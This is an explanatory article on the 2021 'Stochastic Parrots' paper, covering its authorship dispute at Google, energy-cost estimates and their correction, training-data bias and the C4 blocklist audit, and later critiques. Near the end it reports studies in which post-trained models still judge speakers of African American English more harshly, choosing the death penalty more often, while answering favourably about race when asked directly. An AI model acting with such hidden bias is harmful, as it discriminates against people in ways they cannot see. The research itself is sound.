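# "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots": the 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru, McMillan-Major and Mitchell

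## The paper, its authors and its influence

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?*, by Emily M. Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, is a research paper about the costs and risks of building ever larger language models, the kind of software that now runs chatbots. The authors presented it on 10 March 2021 at FAccT, an Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington. Gebru is a computer scientist who helped lead an AI ethics research team at Google until December 2020.

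"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that training large models takes a great deal of energy and money, and that the people who suffer the environmental damage are rarely the people who benefit. It also argues that developers gather so much text from the web that nobody knows what is in it, and that this text over-represents the views of a society's dominant groups. Its last main argument is that a language model produces fluent text without meaning anything by it, and that readers who forget this will trust the text too much.

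"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" rests on earlier research. In *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, a long WIRED article, Simonite (2021) notes that the paper had no new experimental results, that Mitchell, one of the Google authors, expected it to seem boring, and that an academic who saw it after submission found it "middle of the road".

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" does not specify a size at which a model becomes too big. Its closest equivalent is a rule that researchers should create only datasets they can document properly. Most of its other advice is about what researchers should do before building anything. They should weigh the environmental impact and financial cost, and work out who might suffer from the system's errors or misuse, including people who will never use it. They should also hold "pre-mortems", a business exercise in which a team imagines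 that its project has failed and reasons back to the causes. The paper also calls for more research that does not depend on larger models.

### Language models in 2020

Bender and colleagues use "language model" (LM) to mean a system trained to predict pieces of text from the text around them. Given the start of a sentence, some models assign a probability to each word that could come next, while others fill gaps in the middle of a passage.

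The model contains adjustable numbers called parameters, and its size is usually measured by how many it has. Training sets their values. The model predicts a word in a real text, and the training software compares the prediction with the actual word, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make that word more probable. This process repeats many times across a huge collection of text, the training data. Training happens once, whereas inference is the computation that takes place each time somebody uses the finished model. Developers now usually add post-training, in which human ratings or rewards for correct answers shape how the model responds. The models that "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" discusses were mostly plain text predictors.

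Engineers have used language models since the early 1980s, first in speech recognisers and later in translation systems, to help pick the most likely sentence from several candidates. These early "n-gram" models predicted each word from the words before it, usually five or fewer. Neural networks later replaced them. Adding parameters to one common type of network, the LSTM, brought little noticeable gain, but the transformer, a newer design, kept improving as developers added parameters and data. That gave laboratories a reason to build larger models, and Bender and colleagues expected them to continue as long as larger models performed better.

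The authors list twelve recent models in a table. Three of them are enough to show the growth that prompted the paper:

| Model | Developer | Year | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Google | 2019 | 340 million | 16 GB |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 2020 | 175 billion | 570 GB |
| Switch-C | Google | 2021 | 1.57 trillion | 745 GB |

From the first row to the last, the number of parameters grew about 4,600-fold and the amount of text about 47-fold. Even BERT's training text came to 3.3 billion words by Simonite's count, which is large by human standards. The parameter column overstates the growth in computation, because Switch-C uses only a fraction of its parameters on any given piece of text. Some developers were also making smaller models, such as DistilBERT, a compressed relative of BERT with 66 million parameters. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" mentions such models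 but points out that making them still takes large amounts of data and processing.

### Who wrote it

The paper began in September 2020, when Gebru messaged Bender to ask whether she had written anything on the ethical questions that new language models raised. Bender had not, and they decided to write something together. Bender brought in a graduate student, Angelina McMillan-Major, and Gebru brought in Margaret Mitchell, her co-lead on Google's Ethical AI team, along with three other members of that team. According to Simonite, Gebru told Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, about the draft that October, and he replied that he would learn from reading it. The paper passed Google's internal review, and the authors submitted it to the conference.

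In late November a Google executive, Megan Kacholia, ordered Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove her name and those of her Google colleagues. Gebru offered to take her name off if the company told her who had reviewed the work and how, and set up a more open process for future papers. Otherwise, she wrote, she would leave once she had made arrangements for her team. Kacholia rejected the offer and ended her employment immediately, in early December. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. Dean, speaking for the company, objected that the authors had ignored recent work on making models more efficient and reducing their bias. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper.

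Google suspended Mitchell on 20 January 2021 and dismissed her on 19 February. She announced the firing on Twitter that day, Fortune (2021) reported. The company said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies, in part by taking confidential documents out of the company. Simonite's sources inside Google say that Mitchell had written a script to retrieve notes, kept in her work email, about incidents she considered discriminatory. Mitchell and Gebru both say that Google forced them out, TIME reports, and on their account the paper plainly played a part, though on Google's account neither lost her job because of it.

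These events affected the printed byline. Bender and Gebru come first, with asterisks marking them as joint first authors. Gebru's affiliation is Black in AI, an organisation for Black researchers that she co-founded, and Google does not appear. McMillan-Major is at the University of Washington, like Bender. Mitchell is listed fourth as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", of "The Aether", with a Gmail address under that name.

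"Shmitchell" is Margaret Mitchell, and the timing probably explains the pseudonym. In February 2021, *Stochastic Parrots* in the London Review of Books described a preprint that already used the name and said that Mitchell was suspended. She was then still employed by Google, which had told its staff to take their names off the paper. Google had dismissed her by 1 March, when the ACM published the final version, but the pseudonym stayed. Her listed affiliation, "The Aether", may allude to Gebru's written reply to objections from inside Google. Gebru had not known who was objecting, and she titled the reply "Addressing Feedback from the Ether at Google", but the connection is a guess.

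The paper lists four authors, but according to its acknowledgments it represents the work of seven people, some of whom "were required by their employer to remove their names". In *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, the slides for a talk to a Swedish audience, Bender (2022) names the other three as Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson. All three appear in the published paper among the people thanked for comments, as does Samy Bengio, the manager whom Kacholia had told to read Google's objections aloud to Gebru without giving her a copy.

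Accounts of the affair disagree on the number of authors. Some count Gebru and five others, four of them at Google, which leaves out one of the two people from the University of Washington. The paper's own figure of seven is better because it matches both Bender's slides and Simonite's description of the team. Bibliographic databases follow the printed byline, so they credit Mitchell's work to Shmargaret Shmitchell and omit Prabhakaran, Díaz and Hutchinson.

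### The phrase

"Stochastic" means random, in the sense of following probabilities, and people have long used "parrot" for someone who repeats words without understanding them. The authors combine the two words in a passage describing a language model as stringing word forms together by probability, without reference to meaning.

In a January 2024 Wall Street Journal column, quoted at length in Language Log's *Stochastic popinjay and Perso-Arabic art / adab*, the language columnist Ben Zimmer credits Bender with coining "stochastic parrot". In an interview for Planet Word's *Choosing the 2023 Word of the Year*, he credits her together with her co-authors. Bender told Zimmer that people often attribute the phrase to male researchers instead. The philosopher Regina Rini and the computer scientist Stuart Russell had already used the similar phrases "statistical parrot" and "randomized parrots",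 respectively.

The phrase "stochastic parrot" spread most widely after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Within weeks Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u", applying the description to people as well as language models. According to Tyson in *LLM?*, Bender thinks Altman totally missed the point. In March 2023 the listed authors marked the paper's second anniversary with *Stochastic Parrots Day* (2023), a public event held by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded after leaving Google.

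The American Dialect Society (2024) votes each year on notable new words, and for 2023 it received so many nominations related to AI that it created a special category for them. "Stochastic parrot" won that category, though some accounts record only its nomination. "ChatGPT" led the first round by 111 votes to 106, but "stochastic parrot" won the run-off by 147 to 130. It was also a candidate for the overall Word of the Year, but was eliminated after the second round with 52 votes. "Enshittification", a word for the decay of online platforms, won that title.

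The result is modest evidence of general use. A little over three hundred people took part in an event that the society itself describes as done in fun, and Bender was in the room and spoke about her coinage. The ballot's definition is more informative: a large language model "that can generate plausible synthetic text without having any understanding". The phrase, which comes at the end of the paper's argument about form, meaning and what speakers intend, is used on the ballot as a name for the software, and the disputed conclusion that the software lacks understanding is part of the definition.

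Some people have also heard "stochastic parrot" as abuse. Bender told Zimmer that those who expect language models to lead to human-level AI take the phrase as "an insult to the machines that they have anthropomorphized". Its usage has drifted so far that the authors returned to the subject in 2026. In *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot*, Mitchell (2026) explains the framing as a name for the specific mistake of inferring intelligence from fluent language.

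### Press and citations

Journalists were writing about the paper three months before it was published. *Stochastic Parrots*, a web page on which Bender collects selected coverage, has 34 items in eight languages, among them Japanese, Marathi and Norwegian. The earliest dates from 3 December 2020, and that month's headlines are about Gebru's exit. Nineteen items are from 2021. Only four are from 2022, including an April Bloomberg story whose headline reports that a Google paper had cited the research at the centre of the company's own staff dispute. Seven are from 2023, after ChatGPT had made language models widely known. Bender chose the items, so the numbers are only a rough guide, but they suggest that much of the paper's early fame came from Google's attempt to stop it, and a good part of its later fame from ChatGPT, which did not exist when the paper was written.

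"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" has thousands of academic citations, but the count varies by source. In 2023 the ACM's page for the paper showed two unlabelled figures, 493 and 216,683, which are apparently citations and downloads. In spring 2026 one online catalogue listed 4,893 citations, while at about the same time the academic search engine Scinapse listed 3,149.

A gap of that size is normal. An index can count a citation only if it includes the citing document, and some indexes include preprints, theses and reports while others cover mainly journals and conference proceedings. Indexes also differ in how well they match garbled or incomplete references to the right paper. The ACM figure is low partly because it is three years older.

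The paper has readers well beyond the computer scientists to whom the authors addressed their advice. The citing works shown on its ACM page in 2023 included a survey of machine learning for tackling climate change and an article in *Technical Communication Quarterly* on the analysis of rhetoric. *Unsafe AI for Education* (2025) is an interview with Bender about how the parrot metaphor has shaped the way teachers and the public talk about language models. Citation counts do not distinguish scholars who accept the authors' claims from those who cite the paper to dispute it or only to give a source for the phrase.

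## Environmental and financial costs

Bender and colleagues first object to ever larger models because of the resources needed to build them. Training requires specialised chips that few laboratories can afford and electricity, which in many places still comes from coal and gas. Larger models need more of both. They cite an estimate that the computation used to train the largest deep learning models had increased 300,000-fold in six years. They also argue that climate change does most harm to people whom language technology hardly serves.

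The figures in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" come from *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019), which estimates the energy use, emissions and rental cost of several language systems. Training one Transformer with "neural architecture search" emitted an estimated 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, as much as an average person emits in 57 years at about 5 tonnes a year. The search raised the model's English-to-German translation score by 0.1 points on BLEU, a scale that measures overlap with human translations, and cost about $150,000 in computing.

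In an architecture search, software, rather than an engineer, chooses a network's design. It generates many candidates, trains each for a while, drops the weak ones and continues with the rest. Google researchers ran this search in 2018, and it went through 15,000 candidates and 979 million training steps. An ordinary training of the same Transformer takes 300,000 steps, and Strubell and colleagues put its emissions at 192 pounds (87 kilograms), less than a three-thousandth of their figure for the search. They calculated the search's emissions from the number of steps Google had published. Bender and colleagues incorrectly write as if Strubell's team had run the search.

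Bender and colleagues ask whether it is fair that the environmental harm from English models should fall on residents of the Maldives, which may be under water by 2100, or on the 800,000 people in Sudan hit by floods, when nobody builds similar models for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic. They see the same pattern within rich countries, where voice assistants suit people who can afford the device and speak a variety of language it handles. The expense of training also limits who can do the research.

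Strubell's team studied training, but "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also notes that inference may end up costing far more once a company puts a model into service. In that case, a model that is expensive to train but cheap to run could be the better choice.

### The correction to the 284-tonne figure

A month after the conference, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, recalculated the figure and found it 88 times too high. The team, from Google and the University of California, Berkeley, included the researchers who had run the search and Jeff Dean, who had objected to the parrots paper inside Google. They had a stake in the result, but they also had access to the records and explained their calculation clearly enough for readers to follow.

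The method multiplies four numbers: the chips in use, the training steps, the hours per step, and the emissions per chip per hour. The two versions differ in the first and third:

- Strubell's estimate: 8 chips × 979 million steps × 0.00028 hours × 0.2855 pounds = 626,155 pounds, or 284 tonnes.
- Corrected estimate: 1 chip × 979 million steps × 0.00012 hours × 0.2855 pounds = 33,544 pounds, or 15.2 tonnes.

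Strubell's team had assumed that the search trained every candidate at full size. Google had used a "proxy task", a smaller version of the model that processed an eighth as much text at each step, and had trained only the best candidates at full size. That mistake inflated the estimate by a factor of almost 19. The rest of the overestimate came from Google's own chips, which did 3.3 times as much work per unit of energy as the ones Strubell had assumed, and its data centre, which used much less energy for cooling and other overheads. With those adjustments the total falls to 3.2 tonnes. Patterson and colleagues concede that the error was easy to make, because the original publication had scattered the necessary details over several subsections.

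The same team calculated emissions for several large language models. Dividing by the 5 tonnes that Bender and colleagues use gives a common scale:

| Computation | Tonnes of CO2 | Years of an average person's emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture search, Strubell's estimate | 284 | 57 |
| Same search with the proxy task, average US data centre | 15.2 | 3 |
| Same search as Google ran it | 3.2 | 0.6 |
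| Training Switch Transformer (1.5 trillion parameters) | 72 | 14 |
| Training GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 552 | 110 |

The paper's example was wrong, but its general point about training still holds. One training run of GPT-3, a model listed in the paper's table, emitted nearly twice the disputed figure and would have been a much better example. The candidates in the search had only about 64 million parameters each, so their emissions had little to do with large models. Patterson and colleagues also point out that developers run such a search once for a whole class of problems and reuse the result. The design it found later saved 48.5 tonnes in training a single Google chatbot, about 15 times what the search had emitted.

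The $150,000 figure is more reliable than the emissions figure given with it. Strubell and colleagues calculated the cost separately, by multiplying about 32,600 hours on Google's chips by the public rental price, and the corrected account gives the same number of hours.

The energy needed for training does not always grow with model size. Switch Transformer has almost nine times as many parameters as GPT-3 but uses only a fraction of them at a time, and training it took about a seventh of the energy. Emissions also depend on where a model is trained, since the carbon emitted per unit of electricity varied five- to tenfold between sites, even within one company.

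The published figures are too low in another respect, because they cover only the final training run. Strubell and colleagues found 4,789 training jobs over six months in the logs of a language system that one of them had helped to build. Together, these jobs took about 2,000 times as many hours as training the model once. Patterson's team agrees that the final run understates the total, but the one comparison it cites, from a different kind of project, found that exploration used about as many resources as the final training.

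A year later, much of the same team predicted in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) that total emissions from training would fall if the whole field adopted the best models, chips and data centres. The energy used to train the largest models has instead risen steeply. Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, cites a reported 0.31 terawatt-hours (TWh, a billion kilowatt-hours) for training xAI's Grok 4, about 240 times the energy used for GPT-3. At the carbon intensity that Patterson's team assumed for GPT-3, this would mean emissions of roughly 133,000 tonnes.

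In 2021, the worry was that universities could not afford costs of $150,000. Companies rarely publish the cost of a training run, but their spending on buildings and chips gives an idea of the barrier to entry. The International Energy Agency reported in its 2026 analysis, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, that the largest technology companies' capital expenditure passed $400 billion in 2025, and expected it to rise another 75% in 2026. Most of this money goes on data centres.

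### Energy per prompt and energy in total

There was little public evidence on the energy use of inference until Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured it on Google's own machines in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*. The median text prompt to the Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh), about as much as nine seconds of television. This figure includes idle machines and cooling but not training, and it had fallen 33-fold in a year. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, a Microsoft study, estimates a similar median of 0.31 Wh for large, well-run services. Both numbers come from companies that sell AI, but they are close to outside estimates, and an ordinary chatbot question now uses very little electricity.

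Total electricity consumption is nevertheless rising. The IEA estimates that data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, up 17% in a year, and projects that they will use about 950 TWh in 2030, or 3% of the world's electricity. Consumption by AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025. Ritchie estimates that AI accounts for about 0.5% of the world's electricity use.

Total energy use depends on the energy each kind of task takes and how often it is done. The savings have been outpaced because more people use AI and they ask for heavier work. The IEA reports that active users at the major providers tripled in a year. The heavier work comes mainly from agents, programs that call a model repeatedly while they plan, write code and check results. In The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI* (August 2026), the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather examined eight weeks of his own use of a coding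 agent. His 1,138 prompts set off more than 14,000 calls to the model, and 96% of the text it processed was earlier context, reprocessed at every step. He estimates that each prompt used about 150 Wh (range 60 to 290), some 600 times the energy of a median chat prompt. He is a heavy user, and he had to infer the energy from published conversion factors because the developer discloses no energy figures.

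A shift towards agents can quickly cancel an efficiency gain. A 33-fold fall to 0.24 Wh means Google's median prompt used about 8 Wh a year earlier. Suppose one prompt in twenty now goes to an agent at 150 Wh and the other nineteen use 0.24 Wh each. The average is then 7.7 Wh, which erases nearly all of the saving even if the number of prompts stays the same. Lower prices also encourage people to use more, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox.

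Agents can also be inefficient when they work through jobs one at a time. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) compared an agent working this way with a server that handled many requests at once. The agent's setup used 63 times as much energy per word fragment produced, partly because the chips sat idle while other software ran. That is a laboratory worst case, and a busy commercial service should do better. It is hard to tell how much better, because the energy use of agents was still "largely unexplored" in November 2026, according to the review *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference*.

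It is also unclear how the total divides between training and inference. Ritchie calculates that ten billion chatbot questions a day, at a high estimate of 1 Wh each, would use 3.65 TWh a year, about 2% of the 155 TWh that AI data centres used in 2025. The reported energy used to train Grok 4 equals 0.2% of that total. The rest must include agents, video, AI features in search engines and social media, and experiments before final training runs, but companies do not publish the breakdown. The paper's remark about inference is probably right for widely used models. Patterson's team had already cited industry estimates that inference made up 80–90% of machine learning computation.

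Bender and colleagues' recommendation that researchers judge models by their energy use as well as their scores looks stronger now than in 2021. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs across Benchmarks, Reasoning Modes* (2026) tested models that anyone can download on a hard mathematics competition. Among those that answered more than 80% correctly, the energy per correct answer ranged from 1.5 to 50 Wh depending on the model and the hardware, a 33-fold difference that leaderboards typically omit.

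### Who bears the burden

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" is right that language models contribute to climate change, but their contribution is small. The IEA expects emissions from data centres to double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, which would still be only around 2% of emissions from electricity generation, and data centres do much besides running language models. People in the Maldives will bear some of the resulting damage, as the paper argues, but AI causes a small part of the threat they face.

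The local burden is easier to see, and it falls mostly in rich countries. According to Ritchie, data centres use about 5% of the electricity in the United States, but more than 20% in Ireland and more than a quarter in Virginia. In the IEA presentation *Key questions on energy and AI*, Kauf (2026) counts 21 large AI data centres that companies are building in the United States, and all but two lie no more than 65 kilometres from a city of at least 100,000 people. New demand can raise electricity prices for neighbours where supply is tight, and lower them where the grid has spare capacity.

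The IEA reports growing local resistance to data-centre projects, along with rising concern about electricity prices and the environment. Data Center Watch counted 20 American projects, worth an estimated $98 billion, that opposition blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. This opposition is evidence of what residents fear, which may differ from how a data centre ends up affecting them. It also doesn't confirm the paper's claim that marginalized groups in rich countries suffer most, because neither the count of projects nor Kauf's distances distinguish poor neighbourhoods from wealthy ones. It does point to a difference implied by the paper's argument, which is that people in an American town can sometimes stop a data centre, unlike people in the Maldives.

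### The missing benefits

In *The Slodderwetenschap (Sloppy Science) of Stochastic Parrots*, the philosopher of science Lissack (2021) argued that costs alone cannot show whether something is worth doing. He had read a draft of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" that circulated in December 2020. He thought its questions were important but called the treatment "a mere recitation of potential 'harms' as if benefits did not matter". He argued that readers cannot judge the trade-off on energy without knowing how often developers incur the costs and what each run of a model yields in return.

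"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also considers the benefits of large language models. It tells researchers to weigh them against the risks, and section 7 discusses a case where abandoning large models might hurt people the paper aims to protect. Language models had helped to improve speech recognition, which can provide captions for Deaf and hard-of-hearing people. Bender and colleagues reply that there are other ways to improve speech recognition, and that the largest models were too slow for live captions anyway. If large models proved essential, they would keep them for captioning and look for ways to limit the harm from other uses, such as watermarks that make synthetic text detectable. They add that automatic captions may never be good enough to replace human ones.

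This answers Lissack only in part. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" names a benefit without estimating its size, and the benefit it names did not depend on the largest models. GShard, a Google translation system with 600 billion parameters that appears in the paper's table, would have been a harder case. Patterson and colleagues report that training it emitted 4.3 tonnes, after allowing for Google's purchases of clean energy. GShard raised translation quality by an average of 13.5 BLEU points across 100 languages, compared with separate smaller models for each. Languages with little available text, such as Yoruba, gained more than Spanish.

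## Training data, bias and harms to marginalized groups

Bender and colleagues argue that even a large sample of the web does not represent all points of view in fair proportion, because some people's opinions are lost at each step before they reach a training set, most often those of people with little power. They call what remains the "hegemonic viewpoint", the outlook of a society's dominant groups. They say that in American and British English, white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views are more common in the training data than in the population.

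### How web text narrows

Internet users are younger than the population as a whole and more likely to live in rich countries. Developers then choose particular sites as sources of training data. OpenAI built the training set for GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, from pages linked on Reddit. A 2016 Pew Research Center survey found that 67% of Reddit's US users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Wikipedia is another common source, and surveys have found that 8.8 to 15% of its editors are women or girls.

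The paper cites research documenting several cases in which Twitter suspended people who had received death threats but left the senders' accounts up. When targets of harassment leave a site or stop posting, it becomes less welcoming to others like them, who then contribute even less text.

People who leave a platform may post elsewhere online, but a web crawler finds pages by following links and may never reach theirs. For example, older adults in the US and UK have blogged at length about age discrimination. Few other sites link to their blogs, so a crawler is less likely to collect them.

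Finally, developers filter the data they have collected. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to keep the web pages that most resembled GPT-2's training data, which came from pages linked on Reddit, so the tastes of Reddit users influenced a much larger dataset. The filter removed a lot of gibberish, but nobody measured what else it removed.

The Reddit figures are weaker evidence than they look because GPT-2 learned from pages that Reddit users linked to. The survey therefore describes the people who chose the text, who may differ from those who wrote it. The paper also infers from who takes part online that extreme views are over-represented, but it doesn't count such views in any dataset. Its claim about filtering is easier to test.

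### The C4 blocklist

C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is a dataset Google made from an April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Google used C4 to train Switch-C, the largest model in the paper's table. To clean the dataset, Google's researchers discarded every page containing any word on a public list of about 400 "Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words". Most of the words relate to sex, and a handful are racial slurs or white supremacist terms.

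One of the words on the filter's list is "twink", gay slang for a slim young man. Gay men may use it inoffensively on pages written for each other, but the filter discards any page that contains it. Bender and colleagues predicted that the list would weaken the influence of online spaces built by and for LGBTQ people, and that models would be trained on less text in which groups reclaim slurs or describe themselves positively. They credit the observation to the researcher William Agnew.

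The prediction soon got a test. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt C4 with and without the blocklist and compared the two versions. Agnew and Margaret Mitchell were both on the team, so it was hardly neutral, but it published the datasets for others to check. The team used software to estimate which variety of English each page was closest to:

| Variety of English | Share of its pages the list removed | Share of all pages in the finished C4 |
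|---|---|---|
| African American | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

The software learned these varieties from 60 million tweets matched with census data on race. It classifies writing style, so it would probably label a Black journalist's standard English as White-aligned.

The blocklist removed a much larger share of pages in minority varieties of English, but it explains little of their scarcity in C4. About 0.07% of C4's 365 million pages, or 256,000, are in African American English. If the list removed 42% of such pages, there were about 440,000 before it was applied, or only 0.11% of 395 million. Either few people publish web pages in African American English or an earlier step had already removed them. One earlier filter, for example, dropped any page that language-detection software was less than 99% sure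 was English. The calculation supports the paper's account of losses at every stage, though the blocklist, its most vivid example, caused one of the smaller losses.

The list also removed many pages it was not meant to catch. Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the removed pages by vocabulary and found that only 31% belonged to groups that were largely sexual. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics. Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than pages that mentioned race or ethnicity. In a sample of removed pages that the team read, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" contained nothing offensive or sexual, and several discussed same-sex marriage or dating.

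Page length may also explain some of the errors. The list removed about 8% of the pages but 21% of the text, so a removed page was on average about three times as long as one that stayed. A single listed word is enough to disqualify a page, and a long legal or medical document is more likely to contain one.

The audit also found that 51% of a sample of C4's pages came from servers in the United States. Nigeria has tens of millions of English speakers but hosted 0.03% as many pages as the United States. Websites often use servers abroad, so server location is only a rough guide to where the writers live, but the gap is too large for foreign hosting to explain all of it.

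### Value lock

Bender and colleagues use "value lock" for the risk that systems trained on old text will entrench older, less inclusive language. Their example is Black Lives Matter, the movement against police violence towards Black people. As the movement grew, Wikipedia's editors covered shootings of Black people more fully and more quickly. They also wrote or updated articles about earlier deaths, connecting incidents that had been treated separately. A model trained on text from before those edits learns the older version, in which many of the deaths are missing or unconnected.

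A language model's training data can miss recent social movements. Google published Switch-C in January 2021, but its training dataset, C4, contained only text from April 2019 or earlier, more than a year before the worldwide protests over the murder of George Floyd. A movement that the press ignores may not appear in the data at all. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" adds that news outlets tend to overlook peaceful protests and report violent ones, usually critically.

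Bender and colleagues doubted that even large companies could afford to retrain their models often enough to keep up with changes in language. They were too pessimistic, since the leading developers now release new models several times a year. But a new model still learns mostly from writing from earlier years, so retraining adds new ways of speaking without removing the old ones.

### From biased text to harm

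Dodge's team looked in a model's training data for the source of one of its biases. They put 294,000 questions to a question-answering model built on C4. Each question named people from two ethnic groups and asked which of them had some good or bad quality, with no evidence either way. The model favoured "Jewish" and disfavoured "Arab" more than almost any other group. In C4 itself, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, against 65.7% near "Arab". The gap was smaller in New York Times articles, at 4.5 points, and absent in Al Jazeera articles. This correlation suggests that the choice of sources matters, though the team notes that it does not prove the text caused the model's bias.

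"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" describes several ways a language model's bias against a group could hurt people. Readers who belong to the group may feel insulted or diminished, while other readers may have a stereotype confirmed and go on to discriminate. The biased wording can be subtle. The paper's examples include "woman doctor", which treats doctors as male by default, and "tantrum" for a woman's account of sexism.

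A language model can also be part of software that sorts text or people. Its biases then affect decisions, and neither the person using the software nor the person being assessed is likely to notice. *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, published by Tech Policy Press, cites Mobley v. Workday, a lawsuit over AI hiring tools, and argues that companies buying such tools cannot assess their legal risk without knowing something about the training data.

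Biased output may also end up in the training data of later models. C4 already contained machine-made text that nobody had set out to include, including machine-translated patents. Its largest single source was Google's patent site, which uses machine translation for patents from offices that require a language other than English. More than a tenth of the patents came from such offices.

Language models also memorize parts of their training data, and an attacker can prompt them to reproduce names and contact details. This can harm people even if the output is unbiased and nobody believes it. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" cites research showing that larger models are more vulnerable to such attacks. It argues that the harm remains even when the details were already public, because the model gives people another way to find them.

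Testing a model before release would catch some of these problems, but Bender and colleagues give three reasons why an audit cannot find them all:

- Auditors usually score output with other software, which has biases of its own. Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector, rates sentences as more toxic when they mention certain marginalized groups.
- Auditors have to know in advance which groups to test for. Most start from categories in US law, such as race and gender, and may miss a group that faces discrimination elsewhere.
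- People disagree about what counts as harm, and their views change. Men and women differ over what counts as sexual harassment online, so any definition written into software takes a side.

### Whether size is the problem

The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg agreed with much of this, but in *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) he argued that none of the original paper's concerns is really about model size. He wrote that a small model trained on the same text can be just as racist or sexist, and just as hard to interpret. He feared that people would conclude from the original paper's title that small models were safe.

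Gebru replied on social media that she and her co-authors counted the size of the training data as part of a model's size. Goldberg answered that the paper still shows only that a large dataset does not guarantee diversity, not that a large dataset is worse than a small one of the same quality.

The paper's best argument that dataset size matters is based on "documentation debt", its term for having datasets that are undocumented and too large to document afterwards. Without a record of what the data contains, nobody can trace a fault to its source or hold anyone responsible for it. The paper proposes budgeting for documentation at the start and collecting only as much text as the budget covers. By this argument, size matters because a fixed budget pays for less scrutiny of each page as the dataset grows.

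The C4 audit partly supports this. A small team documented 365 million pages two years after the crawl, which is more than the word "debt" suggests. But the team relied on automated counts and samples, could not determine who had written the text, and left personal information and copyrighted material for others to investigate. People can find errors that software misses, but their time is expensive. In an earlier audit, 51 volunteers who together spoke 70 languages checked five multilingual web datasets by eye. The developers of one dataset, OSCAR, revised it in response. They write in *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) that keeping a large multilingual collection up to date by hand is still very expensive and slow.

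Goldberg is right that a small model trained on bad text is no safer from bias, and the paper would have been clearer if the question in its title had been about datasets. But he overstates the point in saying that size has nothing to do with any of the paper's concerns. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" notes that memorization of personal data gets worse as models grow.

Goldberg also complains that the paper takes a political position without acknowledging it. He argues that Bender and colleagues want models to reflect the world as it should be, when there are good reasons to model language as people use it. A toxicity filter trained without slurs cannot recognize them. Historians who study a society through its writings need its prejudices left in, and a novelist may want a character who swears. Goldberg would leave most restrictions on language to the application built on top of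 the model.

Some commenters on his essay thought he had misread the paper, which mostly describes what could go wrong if a model's output reaches the public. He later accepted that this reading would remove most of the disagreement. One commenter also cited Bender's reply that web text is not a natural sample of how people use language. That is a good objection to the idea of a neutral model, because a model that faithfully reflects C4 reflects the Google blocklist used to filter it, as well as the English language.

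### Whether post-training removes the bias

Goldberg preferred to fix behaviour at a later stage, which is close to what developers went on to do. They still train on enormous amounts of web text, then use post-training to teach the model not to produce slurs or endorse stereotypes. The paper had considered further training only briefly, as a possible remedy for value lock. Post-training has made openly abusive answers much rarer, so the models of 2020 are poor evidence of how often today's models produce them.

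Hidden bias has been harder to remove. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave models pairs of texts with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in standard American English, and asked what the writer was like. The texts never mentioned race, but the models linked the African American English versions with more negative traits and less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical murder trial where the defendant's dialect was the only evidence, the models chose the death penalty 27.7% of the time for speakers of African American English and 22.8% of the time for speakers of standard American English.

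When the researchers asked the same models about Black people directly, those with post-training gave mostly favourable descriptions. Human feedback had improved what the models said about race without removing the prejudice about dialect. Larger models also showed less open prejudice but more hidden prejudice, which is some evidence against Goldberg's view that the dangers do not change with model size.

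Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues found a similar split in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025). They adapted a psychological test in which people quickly sort words into pairs, and gave it to eight post-trained models. Models that rejected stereotypes when asked about them still produced stereotyped pairings, for example between gender and science. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so the exact figures are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. The method remains important because only asking models for their opinions would have missed both results.

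### Documentation since 2021

Searching a huge dataset is now much easier than Bender and colleagues expected. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, released OLMoTrace, which searches trillions of words of training text within seconds for passages that match an answer from one of the institute's own models. People find only what they think to search for, so such tools do not replace a description of the data, but they greatly reduce the work of producing one.

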